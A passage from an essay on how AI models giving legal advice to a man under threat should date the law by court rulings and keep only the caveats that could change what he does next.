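The better defence is to date the law by a legal event, such as a ruling. An assistant can check "The court ruled on 10 November 2026" against the judgment, whereas "updated 2026" at the top of a page is almost no evidence that the law on it is current. This won't catch every error, particularly in countries that put few laws online. But the 2018 code, unlike a model's memory, carries its date, which gives an assistant that looks for one a reason to keep searching.

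The other objection is that dates, conflicts and warnings will make the advice hard to find. Nobody seems to have measured how people under threat read such answers, but the worry is reasonable, and a developer who fears blame will be tempted to add caveats. A caveat belongs in the answer only if it could change what the man does next. "Officers have laughed at gay people" meets that test because he might take a friend along. "I am not a lawyer" can be omitted or replaced with a suggestion that he see one. The as-of date adds only four or five words, and it helps him, or whoever helps him, judge how much may have changed since.
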